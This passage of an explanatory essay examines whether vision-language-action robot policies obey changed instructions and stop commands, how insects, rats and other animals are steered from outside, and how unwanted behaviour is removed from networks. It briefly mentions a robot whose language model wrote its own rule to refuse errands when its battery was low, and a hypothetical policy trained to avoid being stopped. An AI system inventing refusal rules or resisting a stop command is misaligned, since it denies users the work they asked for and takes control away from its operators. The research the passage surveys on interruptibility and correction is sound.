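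In π0.5 the part of the network that processes images still located the moved object, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether this information reached the arm. Instructions affect π0.5's movements by two routes. The image-processing part combines the object's name with the picture and passes the result to the part that generates movements, which also receives the text directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn over 200 episodes with moved objects. The unmodified policy reached the object in 29 episodes, compared with none when the image route was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. So the policy was using what the cameras showed, but the direct route tended to steer the arm towards the object's old position.

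In familiar scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so the same test there would have revealed almost nothing. The direct route can't be the whole problem, because outside those scenes the arm still missed the object two times in three with that route blocked. Blocking the direct route and strengthening the image route together worked better. In a larger test, the two changes raised the share of episodes in which the arm reached the moved object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent.

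These two studies disagree about π0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually went for the scene's original object instead of the one requested, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually went to the place where the requested object had been in training. They may have used different fine-tuned copies, or the choice of objects may matter. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In one LIBERO-Object scene, π0.5 followed a switch from the alphabet soup to the salad dressing in 10 of 10 trials when the new instruction came at the very start, but it followed the reverse switch in only 1 of 10.

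### Changing the instruction mid-task

A policy that follows instructions well when they are given at the start may stop following new ones about a second into a task. *DERAIL* (2026) tested this with every ordered pair of different LIBERO-Goal tasks, 90 in all. The arm began one task, and after a set number of steps the instruction changed to the other. The researchers discarded any remaining movements planned under the old instruction and cleared the policy's memory if it had one. The percentages below show how often each policy completed the new task. The policies in the last two rows are *world-action models*, which learn to predict video as well as movements.

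| Policy | Switch at 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1 s | 1.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

Waiting another three-quarters of a second lowered π0.5's score from 90.0 to 34.4 per cent. *DERAIL* attributes this to a *trajectory prior*, a learned tendency to continue whatever task the current image suggests. In the recordings, a gripper that is close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it. To see which part of the image mattered, the researchers let OpenVLA-OFT get partway to a bowl and then changed the instruction to "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, it still did so in 17. When they froze both camera feeds on their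 opening images, so the gripper no longer appeared next to the bowl, it lifted the bowl in none.

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary demonstrations cannot correct this. Suppose that in some situation $\chi$, such as a gripper just above the left-hand bowl, the recordings contain only one instruction, $g(\chi)$. Take any policy $\pi$ that responds to instructions, and construct a deaf copy that ignores the text in such situations and always acts as if it had read $g(\chi)$:

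$$\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid \chi, \ell) = \pi(\cdot \mid \chi, g(\chi))$$

In the training data, the instruction in situation $\chi$ is always $g(\chi)$, so the two policies produce identical outputs on every recorded example and get the same score. The score therefore doesn't favor the policy that follows the instruction. Ten times as many recordings of the same kind wouldn't change this, because none would show the arm close to one bowl when the instruction names the other.

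The proof shows only that nothing in the training prevents a network from coming to ignore instructions. Experiments show that this happens, and when. Li and colleagues used two tasks that differ only in which of two identical bowls the arm should fetch. π0 and π0.5 followed the new instruction in 80 of 80 switches at the very start but only 2 of 80 at step 15, although the gripper would not close on a bowl for another 20 to 40 steps. By step 10, a simple classifier could tell from the images alone which bowl the arm was heading for, with at least 96 per cent accuracy, and success after a switch at that step had fallen to half or less of its starting value. The movement part's attention to the instruction stayed above 90 per cent of its initial level, which suggests that the network was still processing the new words. But by step 20 the new instruction shifted π0.5's planned movement by only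 about 1 per cent of what the new task required.

The account also predicts that a new instruction should work as long as the arm's position is still compatible with it, and Li and colleagues found this too. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 instructions to switch to a different object one second into the task. When the new instruction kept the same bowl and changed where to put it, π0.5 followed it every time up to two seconds into the task. Those switches failed only after the arm had started carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

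### Three ways to make a switch work

*DERAIL* corrects the movements while leaving the network unchanged, a method its makers call *counterfactual action steering*. It queries the policy with the new instruction and then again, for the same image, with the instruction of each task that may be pulling the arm off course. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{final}} = a_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \frac{1}{d_h}\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_h)$$

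Here $a_{\text{new}}$ is the movement under the new instruction, and $a_h$ is the movement under the instruction for an interfering task $h$. The term $d_h$ is the gripper's distance from the nearest recorded positions for that task, so nearby tasks get a stronger correction. The factor $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

Suppose that an arm is on its way to a red block when the operator asks for the blue one, which lies to the right. With the text "pick up the red block", the policy would next move the gripper 4 millimetres to the left. With "pick up the blue block", it would move it 1 millimetre to the left. The new instruction has had some effect, but the arm is still drifting towards red. The difference between the two is 3 millimetres to the right. If $\lambda$ is 0.03 and the gripper is 0.05 metres from the recorded paths to the red block, the weight is 0.6, and the corrected movement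 is

$$-1 + 0.6 \times 3 = +0.8,$$

or 0.8 millimetres to the right, towards the blue block. The numbers are invented, apart from $\lambda$, but they also show where the method stops working. If the policy would move 4 millimetres to the left under either instruction, the difference is zero and there is nothing to exaggerate. *DERAIL* found situations in which the predicted movements nearly coincided in this way.

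On a real arm with red and blue blocks, steering raised the number of successful switches from 22 to 52 out of 80. In the LIBERO simulation, it raised π0.5's success rate for the latest switches from 34.4 to 44.4 per cent. On a second simulated benchmark, with coloured blocks, it raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent for switches at a middle stage of the approach, but only from 0.8 to 14.2 per cent for later ones.

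Moving the arm works much better. Li and colleagues use a separate program to move the arm to a position taken from successful runs of the new task, just before the grasp, and then return control to the unchanged policy. In the two-bowl tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 1.2 to 93.1 per cent when the task was switched after the policy had committed to a bowl. Returning the arm to its starting pose instead achieved 90.0 per cent. Both methods need a clear path for the arm, which these scenes provided but a crowded kitchen might not.

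The remaining option is to supply the missing recordings. Li and colleagues generated 589 episodes in which the instruction changes partway, and trained π0.5 on them. Plain behaviour cloning on this data produced a policy that obeyed 85.2 per cent of such switches, and a modified network that had to locate the named object first obeyed 92.1 per cent. Neither used an outside program. This matches the proof's prediction that ignoring the text increases the policy's training error once the recordings include arms that are near one bowl while the instruction names the other.

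### Telling a moving robot to stop

"Stop" is harder for a robot to follow than "fetch the other bowl" because the recordings it learns from usually contain no examples of stopping. *DERAIL* trained OpenVLA-OFT on ordinary demonstrations plus 100 one-second recordings in which the arm stayed still under the instruction "remain still". It then let the policy begin each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" at five different moments. The gripper travelled 7.85 centimetres on average in the first second after the switch. After five seconds it had travelled 41 centimetres, and in all 50 trials it was more than 10 centimetres from where it had been when the instruction changed.

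A related failure occurs when engineers train a policy never to perform a certain task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then transferred control to a version trained not to perform it. Some versions did not turn on the stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on every time when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding, which would count as a success in a test that checks only whether the robot completed the task.

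Their own method changes the recordings of the forbidden tasks so that the correct output at every moment is a motionless arm and an unchanged grip. The policy trains on these and on the permitted tasks. After a takeover, it completed the forbidden tasks in 1.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.7 per cent for the original policy, and it dropped nothing. In the two suites with detailed results, it still completed 96.9 and 93.1 per cent of the permitted tasks. The policy learned to refuse particular tasks, and nobody told it to stop in the middle of one, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a spoken "stop". It does show that a VLA can learn to hold still partway through a movement. The "remain still" training in *DERAIL* probably failed because it covered far fewer of the situations that arise during a task.

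The best result for a spoken stop comes from a system that can halt the robot without relying on the policy to obey. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) run two copies of a model on a humanoid robot, so that one can listen while the other works. They trained the model on examples with a new input such as "Stop!" inserted at random points in a task, and it learned to answer with a special halt token. Ordinary software detects this token, ends the loop that requests new movements and sends the robot a halt command. The robot stopped in all 30 trials. Before this training, the underlying language model never gave the right response to a stop request.

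Thirty successes in thirty trials rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. The design is still instructive because the operator's command triggers an interruption. A network trained on interruptions interprets the command, and the halt does not depend on the policy, although it does depend on speech and a language model, unlike a hardware stop. VITA-E also switched tasks in 28 of 30 trials. Before starting a new task, its software reverses the arm's recent movements to return the robot to its initial pose, where Li and colleagues found that instructions still work.

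### How long a robot runs on

Even a policy that responds to every new instruction may finish its current action chunk first. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that engineers usually choose by hand how many movements the robot carries out before it looks again, and keep that number fixed. If the robot carries out $n$ movements at $f$ per second, an instruction that arrives just after a chunk has begun waits

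$$T = \frac{n}{f}$$

seconds, and one that arrives at a random moment during the chunk waits half as long on average.

In these tests, OpenVLA-OFT carries out 8 movements per chunk, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 movements a second. VITA-E's model predicts 16 movements at a time and learned from demonstrations recorded at 20 a second, so a robot that finished such a chunk would keep moving for 0.8 seconds. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel 10 centimetres during the first chunk and 20 during the second. Computing time adds to the delay. Li and colleagues measured about 0.1 seconds for one query to π0.5, and if the instruction arrives just after the query begins, the policy plans the whole next chunk without it. With 16 movements, the total is then 0.9 seconds and 22.5 centimetres.

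Engineers can shorten this delay by having the robot carry out fewer movements per chunk, which requires more computation, or remove most of it by discarding the rest of the chunk when a new instruction arrives. VITA-E's halt ends the loop at once, though its language model must first recognise the request. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. Stopping may well be faster because the halt token comes at the beginning of a reply, but the trials measured only how often the robot stopped, not how quickly.

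The chunk delay is small and has a known upper limit, so it is a different kind of problem from the failures to switch. *DERAIL* discarded the old chunk at every switch and still got the results above. When Li and colleagues did the same for π0.5's late switches, success rose from 1.2 per cent to at most 5.0 per cent.

### How far these results reach

Most of these experiments used simulation and policies fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks. This probably makes the policies look worse than they would after broader training. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's internal representation grouped instructions by the object they named before fine-tuning, and largely by scene afterwards. A policy trained in thousands of homes, with many tasks in each, would be less able to infer the task from the scene. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from Physical Intelligence,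 the company behind π0.5, as "steerable", but none of the switching experiments above included it.

The problem has also appeared outside LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues saw it on real robots, and *DERAIL* reports a real-robot test in which the unaided policy managed 22 of 80 switches between two blocks. Lian and colleagues trained models on large, varied collections of real-robot recordings and found that a model without instructions predicted the demonstrators' actions nearly as well as one with them (an error of 0.13 against 0.08). Prediction error is only a rough guide to what a robot will do, but this result suggests that varied scenes don't help much if each scene comes with only one task.

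Xie and Alanwar's 97 per cent is therefore compatible with the very low figures from LIBERO-Object. A policy follows an instruction when its training included different instructions for situations that looked like the present one. The LIBERO-Goal kitchen meets this condition before the arm moves but mostly stops meeting it about a second later. Most LIBERO-Object scenes never meet it. An operator can infer little from a high score at the starting position about whether a robot will follow a new instruction in the middle of a task. The delivery drone was able to turn towards the customer's office in mid-flight because its policy responded to the new subtask. If every training flight had kept one address from take-off to landing, the same drone might ignore a new address once it had lined up with a garden.

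### Whether the robot is resisting

A robot that puts the soup in the basket after its operator has asked for the salad dressing looks stubborn. The words may have reached the network without changing the robot's movements, or the policy may have a goal that persists despite the command, so that it tends to bring about the old outcome even when circumstances change.

Li and colleagues' method of moving the arm happens to distinguish a policy that keeps its old goal from one that continues from what its cameras show. If π0.5 had kept the goal of fetching the first bowl, it would probably have gone back there at least occasionally after the program had carried the arm to the second. It never completed the old task in 160 trials. In the 11 that failed, the arm got stuck or never reached its new position. Without the move, 26.9 per cent of the late switches had ended with the arm frozen and neither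 bowl delivered, which is also hard to explain as pursuit of the old goal. In the *DERAIL* experiments, the researchers had removed the old instruction, the leftover movements and any stored context. Only the position of the arm and the objects remained from the first task, and the policy continued from what its cameras showed of them.

The favourite tasks in Jang and colleagues' experiment resemble goals in one respect, since π0.5 completed some task in 94.0 per cent of episodes without any instruction, but such tendencies can be fragile. When told to "remain still", OpenVLA-OFT lifted the bowl every time if the arm started partway to the bowl. When the arm started 5 centimetres above its usual initial pose, it never lifted the bowl and always ended up closest to the recorded paths to the stove. A learned goal has to persist when circumstances change, as the CoinRun agent's tendency to run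 right did when the coin moved, so a tendency that a 5-centimetre shift can redirect is closer to a habit.

Zhang and colleagues' instruction shortcut fits neither description, because the command does influence the policy, but it sends the arm to the wrong place. This isn't resistance either. All of this evidence concerns policies with little or no memory. The *PEPA* robot, whose language model wrote a rule to refuse errands when its battery was low, could understand a request and still decline it. A policy whose training had given it a reason to avoid being stopped would differ from both.

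In each case the operator sees a robot that carries on despite the command, but the right response differs. If the arm's position has stopped the policy from responding to the command, repeating it won't help, but moving the arm back and giving the command again probably will. If the robot still pursued its old goal after such a move, the operator would have to stop it by a route that bypasses the policy, or change the policy itself.

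## How far animals can be steered from outside

The robot arms that carried on towards the wrong bowl had nothing at stake in reaching it. An animal is a harder case, because hunger, fear and inherited habits already direct its behaviour. Jaeger traces these evolved goals back to the need to stay alive. If they make animals resist outside control, the resistance should appear when people try to steer them. Engineers have tried to steer insects with electrical pulses, and psychologists have tried to steer rats and pigs with rewards. Some parasites control their hosts more thoroughly than either method.

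### Steering an insect through its senses

A cyborg insect is a living insect that carries a small electronic backpack with wires running into its body. *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to 1997, when two researchers guided a cockroach along a straight path. Most systems since then have steered the insect by imitating a sensation. For example, a beetle turns right when its left antenna touches an obstacle. Electrical pulses in that antenna produce the same turn without an obstacle, and the beetle's own nervous system coordinates the leg movements.

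Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, steered darkling beetles, which weigh less than a gram, along a wavy path just over a metre long. They put electrodes in both antennae to make the beetle turn and in both hardened forewings to speed it up. Cameras tracked each beetle, and a computer checked its heading about once a second. If the heading was more than 25 degrees off the direction of the next target on the path, the computer sent a train of pulses to one antenna, at 10 to 40 pulses a second depending on the size of the error. Otherwise it stimulated the forewings.

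With the better of two settings, 73 per cent of runs reached the end of the path. These runs strayed from it by about 12 millimetres on average, roughly half the length of the beetle. Success rates for individual beetles ranged from about 62 to 94 per cent. The researchers ended seven runs by mistake after the beetle had covered at least three-quarters of the path, and counted them as failures, so the success rates probably understate how well the steering worked.

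Operators can also steer cockroaches through another pair of sense organs, the cerci, which stick out at the rear and detect the air movement from an approaching predator. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2024) stimulated one cercus of a Madagascar hissing cockroach and got the turn they wanted in just over 76 per cent of trials (*Locomotion Control of Cyborg Insects by Charge-Balanced Biphasic Electrical Stimulation*). A signal to the left cercus caused a right turn. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a left turn from the left cercus in the same species (*Cercus Electric Stimulation Enables Cockroach with Trajectory Control and Spatial Cognition Training*), so an engineer can't assume that one laboratory's results will hold for another's insects.

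Animals can be steered through their senses without electrodes. *Light-Guided Cyborg Beetles* (2025) describes a backpack with small blue lamps, worn by a species of beetle that walks towards blue light. The beetles turned more than 60 degrees within seconds towards whichever lamp was on.

Engineers can also bypass the senses and stimulate the leg muscles, which Ma and colleagues say can set a beetle's gait, step length and speed. This is an override in the strict sense, because the current replaces movements that the insect's nervous system would have produced. Pulses to an antenna don't quite fit any of the four operations. The equivalent for a robot would be to falsify $I_t$, the camera images in the formula for its policy, and leave the choice of action to the policy. Someone could do this to the delivery drone by holding a picture of a wall in front of its camera.

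A pulse to both antennae at once is the closest thing to an interruption. In *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains*, a 0.4-second pulse slowed cockroaches, and a 1.2-second pulse had a longer effect and made them walk backwards.

### Why the response fades

Each train of pulses tends to turn the insect a little less than the one before. With unbroken trains at the highest frequencies, darkling beetles lost an average of 0.80 degrees of turn per stimulus, or 24 degrees over 30 stimuli. At the lowest frequencies they lost 0.51 degrees per stimulus. They also became less sensitive to frequency. Over the first 12 stimuli, going from 10 to 40 pulses a second added 17 degrees to the turn, but between the 25th and the 36th it added only 9. Le and colleagues point out that this is a problem for an automatic controller. When the beetle turns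 too little, the error grows and the computer sends faster pulses, which weaken the response sooner.

Engineers usually offer two explanations for why animals respond less to stimulation over time. One is habituation, in which an animal gradually stops reacting to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. The other is damage where the electrode meets the tissue. According to Liu and colleagues, stimulation can leave electric charge at the electrode, and this charge can destroy nerve tissue, corrode the metal and create toxic by-products.

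A habituated insect should recover after a rest, and it may respond again to a strong or unfamiliar stimulus, whereas dead tissue won't recover in a few minutes. Testing the other antenna is less informative, because both explanations predict that it will still work. Le and colleagues cite an earlier system that used high-voltage stimulation to restore a cockroach's normal behaviour, which favours habituation in that case. The beetles with lamps could provide a cleaner test, since they have no electrodes to cause damage. Both causes probably contribute, but nobody has established how much each does. An operator can rest a habituated insect and use it again, but may have to replace a damaged one.

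A robot policy with fixed parameters and no memory can't habituate, so the same image and instruction will produce the same range of movements however often they are repeated.

Burst stimulation might produce larger turns and slow their decline over repeated stimuli. Le and colleagues divided the 0.4-second train into four bursts of 0.1 seconds, with pauses of 0.05 seconds between them, so that the antenna received the same total charge. The average turn grew by about 52 per cent, for example from 23.1 to 35.5 degrees at 18 to 25 pulses a second. The decline slowed by only 7.8 per cent at those frequencies, but by 30 per cent at the highest frequencies, where 30 stimuli would reduce the turn by about 17 degrees instead of 24. The comparison is less reliable because the data for unbroken trains came from an earlier experiment with a different number of beetles, and because a burst train lasts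 50 per cent longer, which gives the beetle more time to turn.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent damage by following each pulse with one in the opposite direction, so that the charges largely cancel. They allowed five minutes of rest between stimuli, so their success rate is little evidence of how quickly the response fades under continuous use. Ma and colleagues varied the site instead, and report that alternating between antennae and cerci gave more than 100 effective controls.

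In the beetle runs that went furthest off course, the computer had stimulated the same antenna about 13 times in a row, compared with about 4 times in successful runs. These beetles kept moving towards the stimulated side, which was the wrong way, so their failures don't look like fading. Le and colleagues suggest that the beetles were following an individual preference for one direction, or behaving as insects do when they walk along a wall with one antenna against it. If the second suggestion is right, the false touch still had an effect, but it triggered a different natural response from the one the engineers wanted.

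A human operator can work around many of these problems. Le, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraborg*, fitted giant burrowing cockroaches with a spring-loaded injector that might one day deliver drugs to people trapped under rubble. An operator steered each insect by remote control past three checkpoints and towards a silicone target. When a cockroach stopped responding to signals in one antenna, the operator sent three or four weak signals to the other, so that it turned the long way round to the right heading. If this failed, the operator raised the signal frequency by 10 pulses a second.

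All 25 runs passed the three checkpoints, and 18 ended with a successful injection. Five of the other seven failed because the operator fired from too far away, and only two because the cockroach turned at the wrong moment. The cockroaches did some of the navigating themselves, since the operator left them alone whenever they were already walking the right way. The success of the U-turn also doesn't show why the first antenna stopped working, because the U-turn would help just as much if the electrode had failed.

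### Steering a rat through reward

Another method rewards the animal for complying. Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, trained rats to follow directions delivered by electrical stimulation of their brains. The group's patent application, Chapin, Talwar and colleagues (2003), *Method and Apparatus for Guiding Movement of a Freely Roaming Animal*, gives the details. Each rat had electrodes in the two areas of the cortex that process touch from the left and right whiskers, and another in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres whose stimulation rats find rewarding. An operator at a laptop could stimulate any of the three sites from up to 500 metres away.

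Training took ten sessions. In a figure-of-eight maze, the rat received reward pulses for running forward and for turning correctly when it felt a touch on its whiskers. Accounts differ on which direction was correct. The patent application describes rats turning away from the touch, as they would from a wall, while Science News' *Rescue Rat* describes them turning towards it. Either arrangement could work, because the reward can teach the rat which way to turn.

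The researchers then found that a reward pulse also made the rat keep going, so they could use it as a signal to move forward. The rats averaged 0.3 metres a second and worked for up to an hour, which was the limit of the test. Operators guided them up a ladder, along a narrow ledge, through a hoop, over piles of broken concrete and into trees. They also got the rats to cross brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid. Harder obstacles took more pulses, and a 70-degree ramp took two rounds of dense stimulation.

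Even continuous stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height, according to a Nature news story reproduced in innovations-report's *Here come the Ratbots*. Talwar said of the rats, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts." The story doesn't give the height or the number of attempts, so it is weak evidence for exactly where the limit lies. Still, the finding fits the results with obstacles. The reward seems to compete with the rat's caution, and more reward overcomes that caution until the danger becomes too great.

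The rats kept responding for an hour, whereas the beetles' turns shrank within a few dozen stimuli. The most likely reason is that the rats had learned that following the cues brought pleasure, while the beetles gained nothing by turning away from a false touch. Chapin and colleagues add that this kind of reward, unlike food, hardly satiates the animal.

Of the four operations, this is the closest to a command. The touch on the whiskers is a signal the rat has learned to act on, like a shepherd's whistle to a dog, and the rat decides how to place its feet. The rats' goals apparently did not change, since Talwar reported that they behaved like any other rats without their backpacks.

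Robin Murphy, who was developing search-and-rescue robots at the time, doubted that the rewards would hold a rat's attention among distractions, or that anyone could guide a rat they could not see. Later results are mixed. Ma and colleagues describe a rat carrying a camera, which an automatic controller steered through a field of obstacles with only 65 per cent success. They also describe methods that need no training, including one that makes the rat turn to escape an unpleasant sensation.

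### Raccoons and pigs that drifted back to instinct

Reward can also undermine the behaviour it has taught. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. Over 14 years they trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases in which the training worked at first and then broke down.

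One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to earn food. It soon learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go, and rubbed the coin against the inside of the box before releasing it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without dropping them. The rubbing and dipping earned no food but got worse over time. The Brelands gave up their planned display of a raccoon putting money in a piggy bank.

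Pigs learned a similar task with large wooden coins and usually had to carry four or five of them to the bank for each reward. For weeks or months they did so quickly. Then they kept dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough and made them hungrier, but the behaviour grew stronger. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough to eat in a day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

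The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. When a trained action resembles one of the species' instinctive behaviours, the animal gradually shifts towards the instinctive one, even if this delays or prevents the reward. Pigs, for example, instinctively root in the ground for food, and raccoons rub crayfish, which can strip off the shell.

This evidence comes from a working business, not from controlled experiments. The Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number and don't say how many raccoons or pigs they trained on these tasks. By their rough figures, about 20 per cent of the chickens that had to peck toy capsules off a slide began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, as if to break open a seed pod, so most kept to the task. Even so, the problem with the pigs is hard to dismiss as an accident, because it recurred in successive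 pigs and grew with hunger.

Later psychologists explained much of the drift through association. The coin regularly comes before food, so the animal starts to treat the coin as it would treat food. If so, the reward itself causes the drift, which would explain why hunger strengthens it. It might also explain why nobody reported drift in Talwar's rats, whose reward involved no food and no object to handle. But the rats' tests may have been too short to show drift, since they lasted an hour at most and the pigs took weeks or months to develop it.

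The Brelands sometimes worked around an instinct by using it. They once wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds scratched at the surface instead, so they turned the scratching into an exhibit in which a chicken seemed to switch on a jukebox and dance. They also found that raccoons would put a basketball through a hoop without trying to wash it, presumably because it was too big.

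### Animals whose behaviour something else takes over

In a few cases, an animal's evolved goals seem to offer almost no resistance to outside control. The jewel wasp needs a live cockroach to feed its larva. It stings the cockroach first in the thorax, which paralyses the front legs for a few minutes, and then in the head, injecting venom directly into the nerve centres. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and after that rarely starts walking on its own. A puff of air that would normally send it running has little effect. The wasp bites off part of each antenna, takes hold of a stump and leads the cockroach to a burrow, where it lays an egg on one of the cockroach's legs and seals the entrance.

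At this stage the cockroach can still walk when the wasp pulls it, and it can right itself if someone turns it over. The neurobiologists Ram Gal and Frederic Libersat traced much of the venom's effect to a nerve centre just below the brain that helps to start and sustain walking. The venom weakens the drive to walk but leaves the ability largely intact, and if no larva eats the cockroach, it recovers within about a week. The wasp has to pull the cockroach because the venom suppresses its goal of escaping without giving it a goal of reaching the burrow.

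Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* go further. An infected carpenter ant leaves its usual paths, wanders and convulses, then bites into a leaf vein or twig near the ground. It dies with its jaws locked, and the fungus grows a stalk out of its head and releases spores. In one species, microscopy showed fungal cells packed around muscle fibres throughout the ant's body but none inside the brain. The fungus may act directly on the muscles, send chemicals to the brain, or both.

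The infected ant's behavior looks more like the result of a replaced goal than the stung cockroach's does, because nothing leads the ant to the leaf. To show that the ant has the goal of biting a leaf at that height, someone would have to block its way or move it and see whether it found another route. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the bite is the last of a series of movements that the fungus triggers, which would be closer to an override.

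Neuroscientists have controlled mice more precisely by switching on AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that is normally active when the animal is short of food. They made these cells sensitive to light and activated them through an optical fibre. Well-fed mice started eating greedily within minutes, without any training, and ate more when the light activated more of the neurons. In later experiments, mice learned to avoid flavours and places they had experienced during the stimulation, so the artificial state is probably unpleasant, as real hunger is.

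Here the researchers controlled a goal instead of a movement. The mouse looked for food and chose its own way of getting it. But mice had already evolved the goal of eating, and the light only determined when that goal took priority. Nobody could use these neurons to give a mouse a new goal, such as stacking coins.

The takeovers succeed because they act on the mechanism that produces the drive, so they don't have to compete with the drive itself. The wasp's sting delivers venom to that mechanism. Natural selection has refined the venom, but it can only weaken a single drive.

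### Whether anyone has replaced an animal's goal

Yu and colleagues came closest to overwriting an animal's goals, using the same pulses that steer a cyborg cockroach. Ten cockroaches each walked up the stem of a T-shaped maze five times, half an hour apart, and each time a signal to one cercus turned them left at the junction. Half an hour after the last run, the researchers let each cockroach choose freely five times. The cockroaches went left about 84 per cent of the time, and all ten preferred that side. Another group, which received the signal only as a punishment after starting to turn the wrong way, went left 54 per cent of the time. A day later, four of the ten guided cockroaches still preferred the left.

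For a short time, the cockroaches did without prompting what an operator had previously made them do. It's less clear that they had a new goal. They always started from the same stem, so their behaviour fits both "turn left" and "go to that channel", just as the CoinRun agent's behaviour on its training levels fit both "go right" and "get the coin". Starting the cockroaches from the opposite side would show whether they were repeating a turn or heading for a particular channel. Even if they did prefer one channel, that would be a small addition to their goals, which presumably still included food and shelter.

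The table sorts the cases by the nearest of the four operations.

| Case | What the outsider changes | Nearest operation | Effect on the animal's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses to one antenna or cercus | what the senses report | none of the four | exploits avoidance and escape |
| Pulses to both antennae | what the senses report | interruption | none that lasts |
| Pulses to leg muscles | the movements | override | bypasses them |
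| Rats with whisker cues | a learned signal, backed by reward | command | exploits the desire for reward |
| Pigs and raccoons with coins | learned behaviour | attempted overwriting | food remains the goal |
| Cockroach after the wasp's sting | the drive to walk | lasting interruption | suppresses escape |
| Ant with the fungus | muscles, and perhaps brain chemistry | override | suppresses them; a new goal is unproven |
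| Mice with light-activated hunger | the strength of one drive | none of the four | switches on an existing goal |
| Cockroaches in the maze | a remembered turn | overwriting, in part | adds a preference that mostly fades in a day |

Evolved goals explain only some of the resistance to outside control. They explain why the rat resists at the edge of a long drop, where its fear outweighs the reward. They don't explain why the beetle's turns get smaller, because habituation and a failing electrode can both reduce the response without involving a goal. They explain the pig's resistance least well, because rooting at the coins works against its goal of getting fed. That resistance comes from an inherited behavior that persists even when it defeats its purpose. Unlike the extra reward that got a rat down a steep ramp, extra hunger made the pig's behavior worse.

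None of these experiments or parasites clearly replaced an animal's goal with a lasting new one. People have made lasting changes to what animals want mainly by breeding them, which changes the offspring but not the parents.

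## Replacing a learned goal by retraining

A person can change what a dog wants only through its senses, its body or its descendants. The engineers at the delivery company can open the file that contains the drone's policy and change any number in it. A network with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the common 16-bit precision, so they can copy it in minutes, retrain the copy while the fleet keeps flying, and load the result onto every drone overnight. If the new version hits chimneys, they can reload the old one exactly as it was. In simulation, they can also run the policy a thousand times from the same point above a street. An experimenter can't do this with a beetle because its response fades with repetition.

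The engineers can change any part of the policy, but they don't know which parts to change. Retraining the drone to follow the river may make it worse at landing in gardens, or may change its route only over the streets that the new training covered.

### Removing a behaviour from a network

OpenVLA has three main parts. An image encoder processes the camera pictures, a projector converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model outputs movements. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) give the example of a robot that grasps a red cup when asked for the blue one. The fault could lie in any of the three parts or in several. If engineers correct only the encoder, the language model may still tend to reach for the red cup, and if they correct only the language model, a wrong link between the picture and the word "blue" may survive.

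Their method for removing such a behaviour starts by sorting recordings into those that show it, those that show behaviour to keep, and similar-looking scenes that must stay unaffected. It then picks out the layers of the network that affect the unwanted behaviour strongly and the rest only weakly. It edits the encoder, then the projector, then the upper layers of the language model, and takes in more layers if the behaviour persists. Training minimises

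$$L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{feat}}-\lambda_2 L_{\text{forget}}-\lambda_3 L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the error on the behaviour to keep and $L_{\text{feat}}$ measures how far the network's internal picture of those scenes has shifted. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on the unwanted behaviour, and $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the distance from what the original policy would have done in the same situations. The minus signs mean that training makes these last two larger.

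The robot performed its tasks better after *VLA-Forget* than after a cruder method that only increases the error on the unwanted behaviour. On recordings from real robots, both methods scored 93 out of 100 for forgetting, but the robot's success rate on its tasks was 78 per cent after *VLA-Forget* and 40 per cent after the cruder method. On a simulated pushing task, the success rates were 69 and 22 per cent.

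Even the better method may hide a behaviour without deleting it. Engineers often round a network's parameters to fewer digits so the network fits on a small computer, and rounding can bring back behaviour that unlearning suppressed. *VLA-Forget* reduced this recovery by 55 per cent compared with other strong methods, but Ranjan and Polyzou warn that it does not provide certified erasure.

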